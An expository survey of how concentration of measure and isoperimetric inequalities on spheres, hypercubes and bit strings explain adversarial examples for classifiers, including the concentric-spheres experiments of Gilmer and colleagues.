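# Isoperimetric inequalities and adversarial examples on spheres, hypercubes and other concentrated spaces

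## Error regions, distance and concentration of measure

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph whose pixel values have been changed by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces the first demonstrations to 2013 and reports that new attacks quickly defeated most of the defences proposed since then. Those failures raised the question of whether a good enough defence could exist.

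A group of theorems, most of them from 2018, partly explains why adversarial examples exist, regardless of how the classifier works. In many high-dimensional probability spaces, any region with a non-negligible share of the probability lies close to almost every point. If that region is the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, then almost every input it gets right is close to a misclassified one. Changing the architecture or the training method helps only if it also greatly reduces the error rate. The argument applies only when the input distribution has this geometric property, and most versions also require the classifier to make some mistakes. Whether photographs have the property is still an open question.

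### The basic quantities

A metric probability space consists of a set of points, a distance d between them, and a probability measure μ, which assigns to each region the chance that a random input falls in it. Write c(x) for the true label of an input x and h(x) for the classifier's label. The error region is

E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)},

and its probability μ(E) is the ordinary error rate. Now let an attacker move each input by a distance of at most r, the perturbation budget. The attacker can reach an error from x exactly when x lies in the expansion E_r, the set of all points within distance r of E. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, accordingly define the adversarial risk as μ(E_r). At r = 0 it is just the error rate again.

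Instead of fixing a budget, one can ask how far a random input is from the nearest error on average. This is the average distance to error, d(E). Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, put the whole puzzle in terms of these quantities: for very accurate models μ(E) is small, and yet d(E) is small too. Adversarial risk and average distance carry much the same information. Since 1 − μ(E_r) is the probability that a random input is farther than r from every error, and the mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of such tail probabilities,

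d(E) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − μ(E_r)) dr.

So any theorem that forces μ(E_r) up quickly as r grows also forces d(E) down.

All of this depends on how you measure distance, and four measures recur. Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and the attacker changes them to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). Two pixels have changed, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4.

| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
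|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of coordinates changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest change to any coordinate | 0.4 |

For strings of bits or other symbols, L0 distance is usually called Hamming distance. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the space. Two images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most n in L0 or L1, √n in L2, and 1 in L∞. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 budget of 10 is under 3% of the largest possible distance, about 388. With an L∞ budget of 10, the attacker could replace the image with any other.

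### A line segment and a long string of bits

In one dimension nothing surprising happens. Let inputs be uniform on the segment [0,1], and let the classifier err on [0, 0.01], a region of probability 1% at one end. Its expansion is [0, 0.01 + r], so the adversarial risk is 0.01 + r and a budget of 0.1 raises it from 1% to 11%. To bring half of all inputs within reach of an error, the attacker needs r = 0.49, nearly half the length of the space. The average distance to error is also about 0.49. (An interval of the same size in the middle would grow on both sides, by 2r, which is still slow.)

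Now let an input be a string of n independent fair bits, with Hamming distance, and let the classifier err on the 1% of strings with the most ones. The number of ones has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. For n = 10,000 these are 5,000 and 50, and the error region consists of the strings with at least 5,117 ones. By flipping at most 117 zeros to ones, an attacker can move any string with at least 5,000 ones into the error region, and half of all strings have that many. With 233 flips, the attacker can do this for 99% of strings. Changing 1.2% of the positions is therefore enough to reach the error region from half the space, compared with moving 49% of the length on the segment.

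The count of ones can be anything from 0 to n, but random variations in the separate bits mostly cancel, so nearly all strings fall in a band around n/2 whose width grows only like √n. A region with 1% of the probability can't be far from that band. It begins about 2.33 standard deviations from the middle, or 1.16√n flips. As a share of the n bits, that distance shrinks like 1/√n: it is roughly 12% at n = 100 and 0.12% at n = 1,000,000. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the same effect on a sphere, where the edge of a polar cap with 1% of the surface approaches the equator as the dimension grows.

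### Isoperimetric inequalities and concentration bounds

So far the errors sat in one convenient place, but a real classifier's mistakes may lie anywhere, so a theorem about all classifiers has to cover every region of the given probability. Some regions are much easier to reach than others. The strings with an even number of ones make up exactly half of the space, and any string outside that set is one flip away from it. The strings with at least n/2 ones also make up about half, but at n = 10,000 it takes up to 116 flips to reach that set from 99% of all strings. Scattering the errors makes them easier to reach, and the defender does best when they are packed into one compact lump.

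In its strict form, an isoperimetric inequality makes this exact by identifying the set of a given size that expands least. The familiar version is that the ball has the least surface area among bodies of a given volume. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, restates this without surfaces, as saying that among bodies of a given volume, the ball has the smallest volume after expansion by a distance t. Letting t shrink to zero recovers the statement about surface area, but the large values of t are what matter here. Talagrand remarks that large expansions look uninteresting only because human intuition fails beyond three dimensions. Harper proved in 1966 that, for fair bits, the sets with the smallest expansion are Hamming balls, meaning all strings within some number of flips of a fixed string. The strings with at least 5,117 ones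 form such a ball, centred on the all-ones string. The numbers worked out above are therefore guarantees for every error region of that size, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use Harper's theorem in this way.

A concentration bound is more modest. It names no extremal set and only limits how much probability can be left over after an expansion. The standard way to express it is the concentration function,

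α(r) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_r) over all regions A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

On the segment [0,1], the worst region is a half at one end, so α(r) = 1/2 − r, which falls linearly. In a concentrated space, α(r) falls much faster, typically like exp(−r²) with constants that depend on the space. The definition covers only regions with at least half the probability, and a useful classifier's error region is smaller than that, but a two-step argument extends the conclusion to small error regions.

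The weaker statement gives looser constants. For strings of n independent symbols, Mahloujifar and colleagues use a bound of Talagrand's, α(r) ≤ 2·exp(−r²/n). At n = 10,000 this bound drops below 1% only at 231 flips, whereas Harper's exact result for fair bits does so at 116. Both numbers grow like √n, but the looser bound holds for independent symbols of any kind, biased or not, and doesn't require knowing the extremal set. Sometimes there is no usable extremal set. In the unit cube, as Shafahi and colleagues note, the shape with the smallest expansion depends on its volume and on r, so their proof uses a lower bound on the expansion that doesn't specify the shape. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that an approximate inequality is enough for conclusions about classifiers, and that mathematicians have many ways of proving one besides isoperimetry.

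### Three definitions of a successful attack

Suppose an attacker moves a point x to x′. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions of misclassification in the literature by what the new prediction h(x′) must differ from. Under the error-region definition, it must differ from c(x′), the true label of the new point. Under the prediction-change definition, it must differ from h(x), the classifier's prediction for the original point, and under the corrupted-instance definition, from c(x), the original point's true label.

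The segment again shows how these differ. Let the true label be 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, and let r = 0.1. The table gives the probability that an attack on a random input succeeds against a perfect classifier, one that switches from 0 to 1 slightly too late, and one that always outputs 0.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
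| Switches at 0.5 (perfect) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Switches at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, an attacker moves x = 0.41 to x′ = 0.51. The classifier outputs 0 both times, which is right for x and wrong for x′. Only the error-region definition counts this as a successful attack. Moving 0.45 to 0.53 changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other two definitions count this as a successful attack even though both outputs are correct.

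Diochnos and colleagues show that if the true label never changes within distance r, so that c(x′) = c(x), the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the classifier is also right about the original input, all three definitions coincide. On the segment, the first condition fails near 0.5. The conditions are more plausible for images, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice, because good classifiers are usually right and a tiny perturbation almost never changes what a picture shows. This does not hold in general. Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions give very different numbers for monotone conjunctions, a simple family of learning problems on bit strings.

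*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball". The corrupted-instance definition is easier to use in practice because checking it requires only the label of the original point, which a test set supplies, while the error-region definition requires the true label of a point nobody has labelled. However, the corrupted-instance definition can assign positive risk to a classifier that is always right, as in the first row of the table. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares the two definitions in the limit where the attacker can move an input anywhere. On the segment, the perfect classifier then has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 and the constant classifier a risk of only 0.5. A learner that minimised this risk would therefore reject the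 perfect classifier, whereas minimising the error-region risk would lead it to the true labelling.

Recent theory still uses the alternative definitions of risk. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) call the prediction-change risk "boundary volume" and the corrupted-instance risk "robust risk". The robust risk is at most the boundary volume plus the ordinary error, because if h(x′) differs from the label of x, then either h is wrong at x or h(x′) differs from h(x).

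From here on, an adversarial example is a point of the error region, and adversarial risk means μ(E_r), except where a theorem uses another definition. This definition guarantees that the altered input is misclassified, and it turns the question into one about the expansion of a fixed set, which isoperimetric inequalities bound. A perfect classifier has an empty error region and therefore no adversarial examples in any dimension, so theorems in this form apply only to imperfect classifiers. Under all three definitions, an attack counts as successful if a suitable point exists within the allowed distance, even though that point may be hard to find.

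### From Lévy to classifiers

The mathematics is much older than its application to classifiers. Paul Lévy observed in 1951 that the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere makes high-dimensional spheres concentrated. According to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (Guédon and Prochno, 2024), Vitali Milman popularised concentration in the 1970s as a phenomenon worth studying for its own sake. Milman had used it to prove that high-dimensional convex bodies have almost spherical cross-sections. Harper's theorem on bit strings dates from 1966 and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality from the mid-1970s. In the 1990s Talagrand developed a systematic theory for products of independent variables. Several applications to classifiers appeared in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues treated the sphere in January. In February, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi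 and Fawzi, 2018) applied the Gaussian inequality, with the prediction-change definition, to data that a smooth generative model produces from Gaussian noise. Shafahi and colleagues treated the sphere and the cube in September. They used the corrupted-instance definition, which lets their theorem cover perfect classifiers as well, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify their definition as prediction change. The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues appeared the same month, and the results of Diochnos and colleagues on bit strings followed in October. More recently, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry on a space of rotations to one kind of network.

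## Uniform data on a sphere

The sphere is the easiest space to start with because mathematicians know exactly which of its regions expand least. Inputs here are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in n-dimensional space (the surface of a globe is the case n = 3). The distance between two points is geodesic, meaning the length of the shortest arc between them along the surface, which equals the angle between them in radians. A cap is the set of all points within some angle of a chosen pole.

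Lévy's inequality compares an arbitrary region A with a cap C of the same probability:

μ(A_r) ≥ μ(C_r) for every r ≥ 0.

*An Isoperimetric Result on High-Dimensional Spheres* (Barnes, Özgür and Wu, 2018) states the theorem in this form. The usual citation is Lévy's 1951 book, but that is a second edition, and *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019) dates the theorem to 1922. For a given error rate on the sphere, the best case for a defender is therefore that the errors form a cap.

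### Why caps expand least

Böröczky and Sagmeister (2022) give a complete proof in *Stability of the isodiametric problem on the sphere*, following an argument by Benyamini. The proof turns any region into a cap through a series of reflections, none of which changes the region's probability or enlarges its expansion.

A plane through the centre cuts the sphere into two halves, and we call one of them the favoured side. Each point has a mirror image on the other side. We build a new region from A one mirror pair at a time. If A contains both points of a pair, the new region contains both, and if A contains neither, the new region contains neither. If A contains exactly one, the new region contains only the point on the favoured side, whichever one A contained. The new region has the same probability as A, because reflection preserves area.

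The new region's expansion is no larger than A's, because a point is always at least as close to the member of a mirror pair on its own side of the plane as to the other member. Suppose z lies within r of a point y of the new region. If z is on the favoured side, then A contains y or its mirror image, so A_r contains z or its mirror image. If z is on the other side, A_r contains both z and its mirror image, because either A contains both y and its image, or y is on the favoured side, in which case y and its image are each within r of both z and its image. In each case z belongs to the region that the same reflection procedure produces from A_r, and that region has the same probability as A_r.

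It remains to show that such steps can lead to a cap. Let C be a cap with the same probability as A. Choose a region that overlaps C as much as possible among those obtainable from A by repeated reflections and their limits. A compactness theorem guarantees that one exists. If this region still differs from C, then C contains a point x that the region misses, and the region contains a point y outside C that is surrounded by a substantial part of the region. Reflecting in the plane that swaps x and y, favouring the side of x, leaves C unchanged because the pole of C is on that side. It also moves some of the region from around y into C. This increases the overlap, which contradicts the choice of region. So C is obtainable from A, and its expansion is no larger than A's.

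### Most of the sphere is near any given equator

The inequality is useful only with a figure for how fast caps expand. Start with a half-sphere. By a bound that Shafahi and colleagues take from a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman, its expansion has probability at least

1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)r²/2).

At latitude θ above the equator, the sphere's cross-section is a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, whose area is proportional to cos^(n−2) θ. The share of the sphere above latitude r, which is what remains when the lower half expands by r, is therefore

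∫ from r to π/2 of cos^(n−2) θ dθ, divided by twice the same integral from 0 to π/2.

This share is at most ½·cos^(n−1) r. The share and this bound both equal ½ at r = 0 and 0 at r = π/2, and differentiating shows that the gap between them widens and then closes, so it never changes sign. Since cos r ≤ exp(−r²/2), the share is at most ½·exp(−(n−1)r²/2). This is slightly better than the stated bound, which has the constant √(π/8) ≈ 0.627 instead of ½. According to *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (2024), Milman and Schechtman's exponent for this sphere has n − 2 in place of n − 1, and their constant √(π/8) is not optimal. The calculation above confirms the version with n − 1.

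On a globe, expanding the lower half by 0.1 radians raises its share from 50% to 55%. For n = 500, the bound guarantees 94.8% after an expansion of 0.1 and 99.997% after 0.2. (A half-measure result of this kind doesn't need caps at all. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, notes that it also follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality of 1887, a lower bound on the volume of a sum of two sets, though the version given there leaves the constants unspecified.)

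The same calculation applies to the upper half, so nearly all of the sphere lies in a thin band around the equator. The band is thin because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same mean, so each has mean 1/n. Height above or below the equator is the size of one coordinate, so it is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n = 500. In that dimension, about 99% of the sphere lies at heights between −0.115 and 0.115, whereas on a globe the same band holds 11.5% of the surface.

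Because the sphere is symmetric, its area must be concentrated around every equator if it is concentrated around one. This is possible because the bands around different equators overlap. Two bands that each hold 99% of the area must share at least 98% of it. In *Phase space measure concentration for an ideal gas*, Creaco and Kalogeropoulos (2008) discuss the objection that a symmetric sphere can't have its area concentrated around infinitely many equators. A random point is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, but not to every direction at once, since the point is itself the pole of some equator.

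### From the error rate to the average distance

Because a cap minimises μ(E_r) at every r, it also maximises the average distance d(E), which is the integral of 1 − μ(E_r). The average distance to a cap of the same measure as E is therefore an upper bound on d(E) for any classifier.

One coordinate of a random point has nearly a normal distribution with variance 1/n. We can generate the point by drawing n independent standard normal numbers and dividing each by the length of the vector they form. In high dimensions that length is very close to √n, so the first coordinate is almost exactly a standard normal number divided by √n. Let t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ(E). A cap of probability μ(E) then begins at a height of about t/√n.

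From a point at height h below the edge, the shortest way in is straight towards the pole. Near the equator, that path gains height at almost the same rate as it covers distance, so its length is close to t/√n − h. This gives an adversarial risk of about Φ(r√n − t) for the cap, and averaging the distances gives

d(E) ≈ [t·(1 − μ(E)) + exp(−t²/2)/√(2π)]/√n.

When errors are rare, this is very close to t/√n. Gilmer and colleagues state the result as d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n) for any model with an accuracy of at least one half. They prove it for the inner of two concentric spheres, and the networks they trained on that data came close to the bound. Their proof has an extra factor of √2 in the distance, which the O(·) hides. When they sampled a million random points and measured the distances to caps, the averages closely matched Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n without that factor. The formula fails for models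 with an accuracy near one half, because it gives zero at one half while the average distance to a half-sphere is about 0.4/√n.

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, t = 2.33, so the cap starts at height 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.104, only six degrees above the equator. The average distance from a random point to the cap is also about 0.104. Two random points are nearly perpendicular and so about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, which makes the nearest error about 14 times closer than another typical input. On a globe, by contrast, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches 11.5 degrees from the pole, and the average distance to it is 1.37.

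The table gives the largest average distance that any classifier can achieve, using the normal approximation.

| Error rate | t | n = 500 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.059 | 0.0059 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.104 | 0.0104 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.138 | 0.0138 |
| 1.6 in a million | 4.65 | 0.208 | 0.0208 |

To double the average distance from 0.104 to 0.208, a classifier must cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of roughly 6,000. The tail of the normal distribution falls so fast that t grows only about as fast as the square root of log(1/μ(E)). Each further equal gain in distance therefore requires cutting the error rate by a larger factor than the last. At a fixed error rate, raising the dimension a hundredfold divides the distance by ten.

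Lévy's inequality also limits how far most errors can be from correctly classified points. The correct region has probability 99%. For n = 500, expanding it by 0.045 leaves out at most about 0.04% of the sphere, so at least 95% of misclassified points have a correctly classified point within 0.045. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not a special class of input on this data. An error found by random testing is usually a slightly altered version of an input the model gets right, so a defender can't expect to find a mark of tampering that distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary errors.

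### Random steps and chosen steps

Random noise rarely turns an input into an error, even though errors are this close to almost every input, because a random step makes little progress towards them. If the errors are in the 1% cap, a point on the equator can reach the cap by moving 0.104 straight towards the pole. A step of length r in a random direction along the surface is spread over n − 1 dimensions and changes the height by only about r/√n. For r = 0.104 and n = 500, that is 0.0047, less than a twentieth of the height needed.

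Much longer random steps don't help much either. At the extreme, a random jump whose endpoint doesn't depend on its starting point is a fresh sample, and it lands in the error region 1% of the time. So testing a model with large random perturbations of this kind roughly measures its ordinary error rate again.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for the simplest case, an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ ≥ ε around the input, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

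½·(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The edge of the cap lies in a flat boundary of this kind, although the noise may now leave the sphere. With n = 500 and noise of up to twice the necessary distance, the probability that the noise crosses the boundary is below 10⁻³¹. With noise of up to ten times that distance, it is at most 4%.

They found a similar gap in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, small chosen perturbations fooled the network ResNet50 on 94.2% of the images they tested. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. Only 2.5% of the images had even one random perturbation that changed the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures with 3,072 values each, the corresponding figure in two-class problems was about 41%.

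These rates are low for the size of the noise, but they are much higher than a flat boundary would allow. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives at most a 0.02% chance that any of 2,000 attempts succeeds. Either real decision boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack often missed errors closer than the ones it found. The experiment supports the general contrast between random and chosen steps in high dimensions, but it isn't evidence that photographs are distributed like points on a sphere.

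### A theorem about classes

The bound on d(E) depends on the error rate and assumes uniform data. Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem that doesn't involve the error rate and lets each class have its own distribution. Let class c have a probability density on the sphere, and let V_c be the maximum ratio of that density to the uniform density. A uniform class has V_c = 1, and a class spread evenly over a tenth of the sphere has V_c = 10. The classifier gives every point on the sphere one label, so at most one label can cover more than half the sphere. The theorem applies to any class whose label covers half or less. The proof has four steps.

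1. Let B be the territory of all the other labels. It covers at least half the sphere.
2. By Lévy's inequality, B expands at least as much as a half-sphere, so B_r leaves out at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)r²/2) of the sphere.
3. A point of class c is safe if the classifier labels it c and no point within r has another label. The safe points are exactly those outside B_r.
4. The density of class c is at most V_c times the uniform density, so a random member of the class is safe with probability at most V_c times the bound in step 2.

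Hence, with probability at least

1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)r²/2),

a random member of class c is either misclassified already or within r of a point with a different label. Straight-line distance is never greater than geodesic distance, and L∞ distance is smaller again, so the same guarantee holds for both.

For n = 500 and r = 0.2, the probability of being safe is at most 0.003% when V_c = 1 and 2.9% when V_c = 1,000. A moderate concentration of the class therefore matters little, because the exponential term soon outweighs it. The premise does exclude a class packed into an exponentially small part of the sphere. Suppose one class is uniform on the cap within 45 degrees of the north pole, the other is uniform on the matching cap in the south, and the classifier divides them at the equator. No member of either class is within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of the other label, however large n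 is. This is consistent with the theorem because each cap occupies so little of the sphere that V_c grows roughly like 2^(n/2). At n = 500 the bound is trivial until r reaches about 0.84. The result therefore depends on the classes being spread out, not on high dimension alone.

This proof expands the set of points that the classifier assigns to other classes, and that set may contain no errors. Suppose the true classes are the northern and southern halves of the sphere, each uniform, and the classifier is perfect. Its error region E is empty, so the bound on d(E) does not apply. But V_c = 2, and the class theorem shows that at n = 500 more than 99.99% of points are within 0.2 of the other label. When an attacker moves a point across the equator, the new label is correct, as it was for the perfect classifier on the segment.

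Counting such a move as a successful attack requires assuming that the true label stays the same within distance r. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the theorem's premises, because the proof works for any labelling of the whole sphere, including the true one. If every point has a true class and the classes are well spread out, then most members of any class that covers at most half the sphere are within a short distance of a point that truly belongs to another class. The assumption can hold for nearly all inputs only if much of the sphere belongs to no class, as with images that show nothing recognisable. The nearby point that the theorem guarantees may then be one with no true class, so the label it receives is neither right nor wrong.

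## The concentric spheres experiment

The bound on d(E) limits how far errors can be from a typical input. A trained network's errors could be much closer, or training might remove them altogether. To find out, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on points from two spheres with the same centre. They described the experiment in *Adversarial Spheres*, the first version of the paper whose bound appears above.

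### The dataset and the attack

Each input is a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius 1 or, with equal probability, on a sphere of radius R = 1.3. The true label is the sphere it came from. A simple rule gets every label right: compute the length of the input and compare it with 1.15, the value halfway between the two radii. The rule is also robust, since an attacker has to move a point by at least 0.15 to change its output. If a network has adversarial examples on this data, the task itself isn't to blame. (The choice of 1.3 was, by the authors' own account, a bit arbitrary, and they did not explore other gaps in detail.)

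The usual attack on an image classifier changes the input in small steps, each of which raises the network's probability for a wrong label, and keeps the total change within a limit. Gilmer and colleagues modified this attack by rescaling the point to its original length after every step, which kept it on its own sphere. The true label depends only on length, so it can't change during the attack. The three definitions of a successful attack therefore coincide for any starting point that the network classifies correctly. This also avoids the weakness of the theorem about classes, which left the true label of the altered point in doubt.

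The attack also tests the hypothesis, popular at the time, that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Any error the attack finds is on the sphere, where every point has the same probability density. The researchers stopped the attack at the first error to estimate the distance to the nearest one. They also ran it until it stopped improving, which gives a worst case.

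### A network with no measurable error rate

The first experiment used n = 500 and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network for a million steps with 50 new random points per step, or 50 million points in all. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors.

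The attack still found errors. The mean distance from a random point to an error on the same sphere was 0.18, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

In theory, the average distance is largest when the errors form a cap. For an error rate of 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to t = 5.20, that distance would be about 5.20/√500 ≈ 0.23. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would have an error rate of about 3 in 100,000, which would have produced nearly 300 errors among 10 million test points. The network's errors are therefore not packed as tightly as they could be. The true gap may be wider, because the attack can miss the nearest error and the error rate may be far below 10⁻⁷.

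Errors are even closer if the attacker may leave the sphere. On average, the nearest point between the spheres that the network labelled "outer" was 0.08 from the starting point on the inner sphere and 1.07 from the origin. The ideal boundary, at radius 1.15, is about twice as far from the inner sphere. These points have no true label because the data never includes them, but they show how far the learned boundary is from the ideal one in some directions.

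Two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space show the contrast. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. In a slice that contained a worst-case adversarial example, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently labelled some points of length greater than 2 as "inner". In a slice through two worst-case examples, it misclassified the entire outer circle. The error rate can still be too small to measure, because a single circle has zero probability on a 500-dimensional sphere.

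The effect depended on dimension. Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on spheres of various dimensions, and the final version of their paper reports that the attack found no errors below n = 100. (The first version gives around 60 as the highest dimension without errors.) For n = 2, a network trained on just 100 points made no visible errors on either circle. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) examined a different cause of errors in two dimensions by removing two opposite quadrants from the training data. The boundary of an ordinary network then flattened across the missing quadrants, while a network with one-bit weights kept a rounder shape. That failure comes from a gap in the data, whereas the 500-dimensional network had trained on points from all over both spheres.

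### Wrong coefficients that average out

A ReLU network's boundary is too complicated to write down, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler design called the quadratic network. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W, squares each entry of the result, adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by a number w and adds a number b. If the output is positive, the network classifies x as being on the outer sphere.

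The sum of squares is the squared length of Wx. For any matrix W, one can rotate the coordinates so that this squared length has no cross terms and equals s₁²z₁² + … + s_n²z_n², where z is the rotated input and the s_i are the singular values of W. Setting the output to zero and dividing by −b gives the decision boundary:

α₁z₁² + … + α_n z_n² = 1, with α_i = −w·s_i²/b.

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, and its half-axis in direction i has length 1/√α_i. The network is right everywhere exactly when the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, so that each half-axis is between 1 and R. The condition is

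1/R² ≤ α_i ≤ 1 for every i,

or 0.592 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 for R = 1.3. If some α_i is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis and the network calls the points there "outer". If some α_i is below 0.592, the ellipsoid pokes out through the outer sphere. One can therefore read off from the coefficients whether any adversarial examples exist on the spheres, without running an attack.

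Training a network with 1,000 hidden units reached a perfect solution when it used fresh random points at every step, but not when it used a fixed set of a million points. The network trained on the fixed set again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the allowed range. The paper gives two sets of figures for this model. The text of the final version gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while a caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹, as does the text of the first version.

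A network can be this accurate with most of its coefficients wrong because the label it gives a point depends on a weighted average of the coefficients. On the inner sphere the squares z_i² add up to 1, so the left side of the boundary equation is a weighted average of the α_i with the squares as weights. At a random point the weights are spread over all 500 coordinates, so the weighted average is close to the plain average, with random variation that shrinks like 1/√n. An inner point gets the right label if the weighted average is below 1, and an outer point if it is above 0.592. If the plain average is about 0.8 and the coefficients don't vary too widely, almost every point gets the right label.

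Suppose, for example, that half of the 500 coefficients are 0.45 and the other half are 1.15. All 500 are wrong, but their average is 0.8. The network misclassifies an inner point only if the coordinates with coefficient 1.15 hold more than 78.6% of its squared length. For a random point this share averages 50% with a standard deviation of 3.2%, so an error requires a share nine standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. But an attacker can cause an error from nearly everywhere on the sphere by rotating a point by 17 degrees, a distance of 0.30, which moves enough of its squared length into the coordinates with coefficient 1.15.

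Gilmer and colleagues estimate error rates with a normal approximation. For a random inner point generated from standard normal numbers u_i, as in the derivation of the bound on d(E), the network makes an error exactly when Σ(α_i − 1)u_i² is positive. The sum has mean μ = Σ(α_i − 1) and variance σ² = 2Σ(α_i − 1)². If it is roughly normal, the error rate is about Φ(μ/σ). They found the formula accurate where the error rate was large enough to measure, but warn that its accuracy so far out in the tail is unclear. The warning is justified, because for the example with 0.45 and 1.15 the formula gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, about a hundred million times the exact value. The figures 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²⁰ are best taken only as evidence that random testing would never find an error.

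They next asked whether a perfect network would stay perfect during training. They started with all the coefficients within the range, where the network gave the correct sphere a probability above 0.998 for points on either sphere. Training still changed the coefficients, because greater confidence in correct answers lowers the loss further. The average loss on test data fell while the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Since these errors were too rare to affect the average, the training objective did not keep the coefficients within the range.

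A network can also show no errors in tests when it is too small to classify every point correctly. A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units and n = 2,000 inputs has at least 1,000 coefficients equal to zero, because W has only 1,000 rows. It must therefore make errors on the outer sphere. After training, its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that reaching zero error may take a much larger network than reaching a very low error rate, in this case twice the size.

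### Trained networks against the optimal curve

The theorem about caps sets a maximum average distance to error for each error rate, and these maximums form an optimal curve. Gilmer and colleagues compared three kinds of trained network with this curve at n = 500: the small ReLU network, the quadratic network, and a larger ReLU network with eight layers and over 29 million parameters. They trained the networks on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or an unlimited supply, and took measurements at several stages of training. They estimated each error rate from 100,000 random points and each average distance by running the attack from 100 points.

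The measurements followed the curve closely for all three designs. A few networks appeared slightly better than the theoretical optimum, but only because of noise and because the attack sometimes misses the nearest error. These misses can make any measured distance too large, so the true distances may be somewhat further below the curve than the plot suggests. The quadratic network, at least, must fall below the curve because it gives x and −x the same label, which prevents its errors from forming a single cap. With two opposite caps that each cover 0.5% of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is about 0.080, compared with 0.104 for one cap that covers 1%.

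The agreement is still surprising, because nothing in the training procedure encourages errors to cluster. But the comparison includes only networks that make enough errors to measure, so networks dropped out as they became more accurate. The first network was the only very accurate one with a reported distance, and that distance was 0.18, where a cap would allow 0.23 or more.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that their theorem reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to why they make any errors at all. On this data that is mostly right. Rearranging the errors of a network already near the curve would gain little, so only a lower error rate can make it much more robust. The conclusion is weaker for very accurate networks, since the first network had room to improve at the same error rate. The conclusion also applies only to attacks that stay on the sphere. A quadratic network with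 every α_i equal to 0.99 makes no errors on either sphere, but its boundary is at length 1.005, so moving a point on the inner sphere outwards by 0.006 changes its predicted class.

*Adversarial Spheres* does not claim that its result carries over to photographs. It calls the dataset extremely simple and unlikely to capture all the complexity of real images, and the final version constructs a set of handwritten digits for which a similar bound would fail. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the same view, presenting the spheres result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

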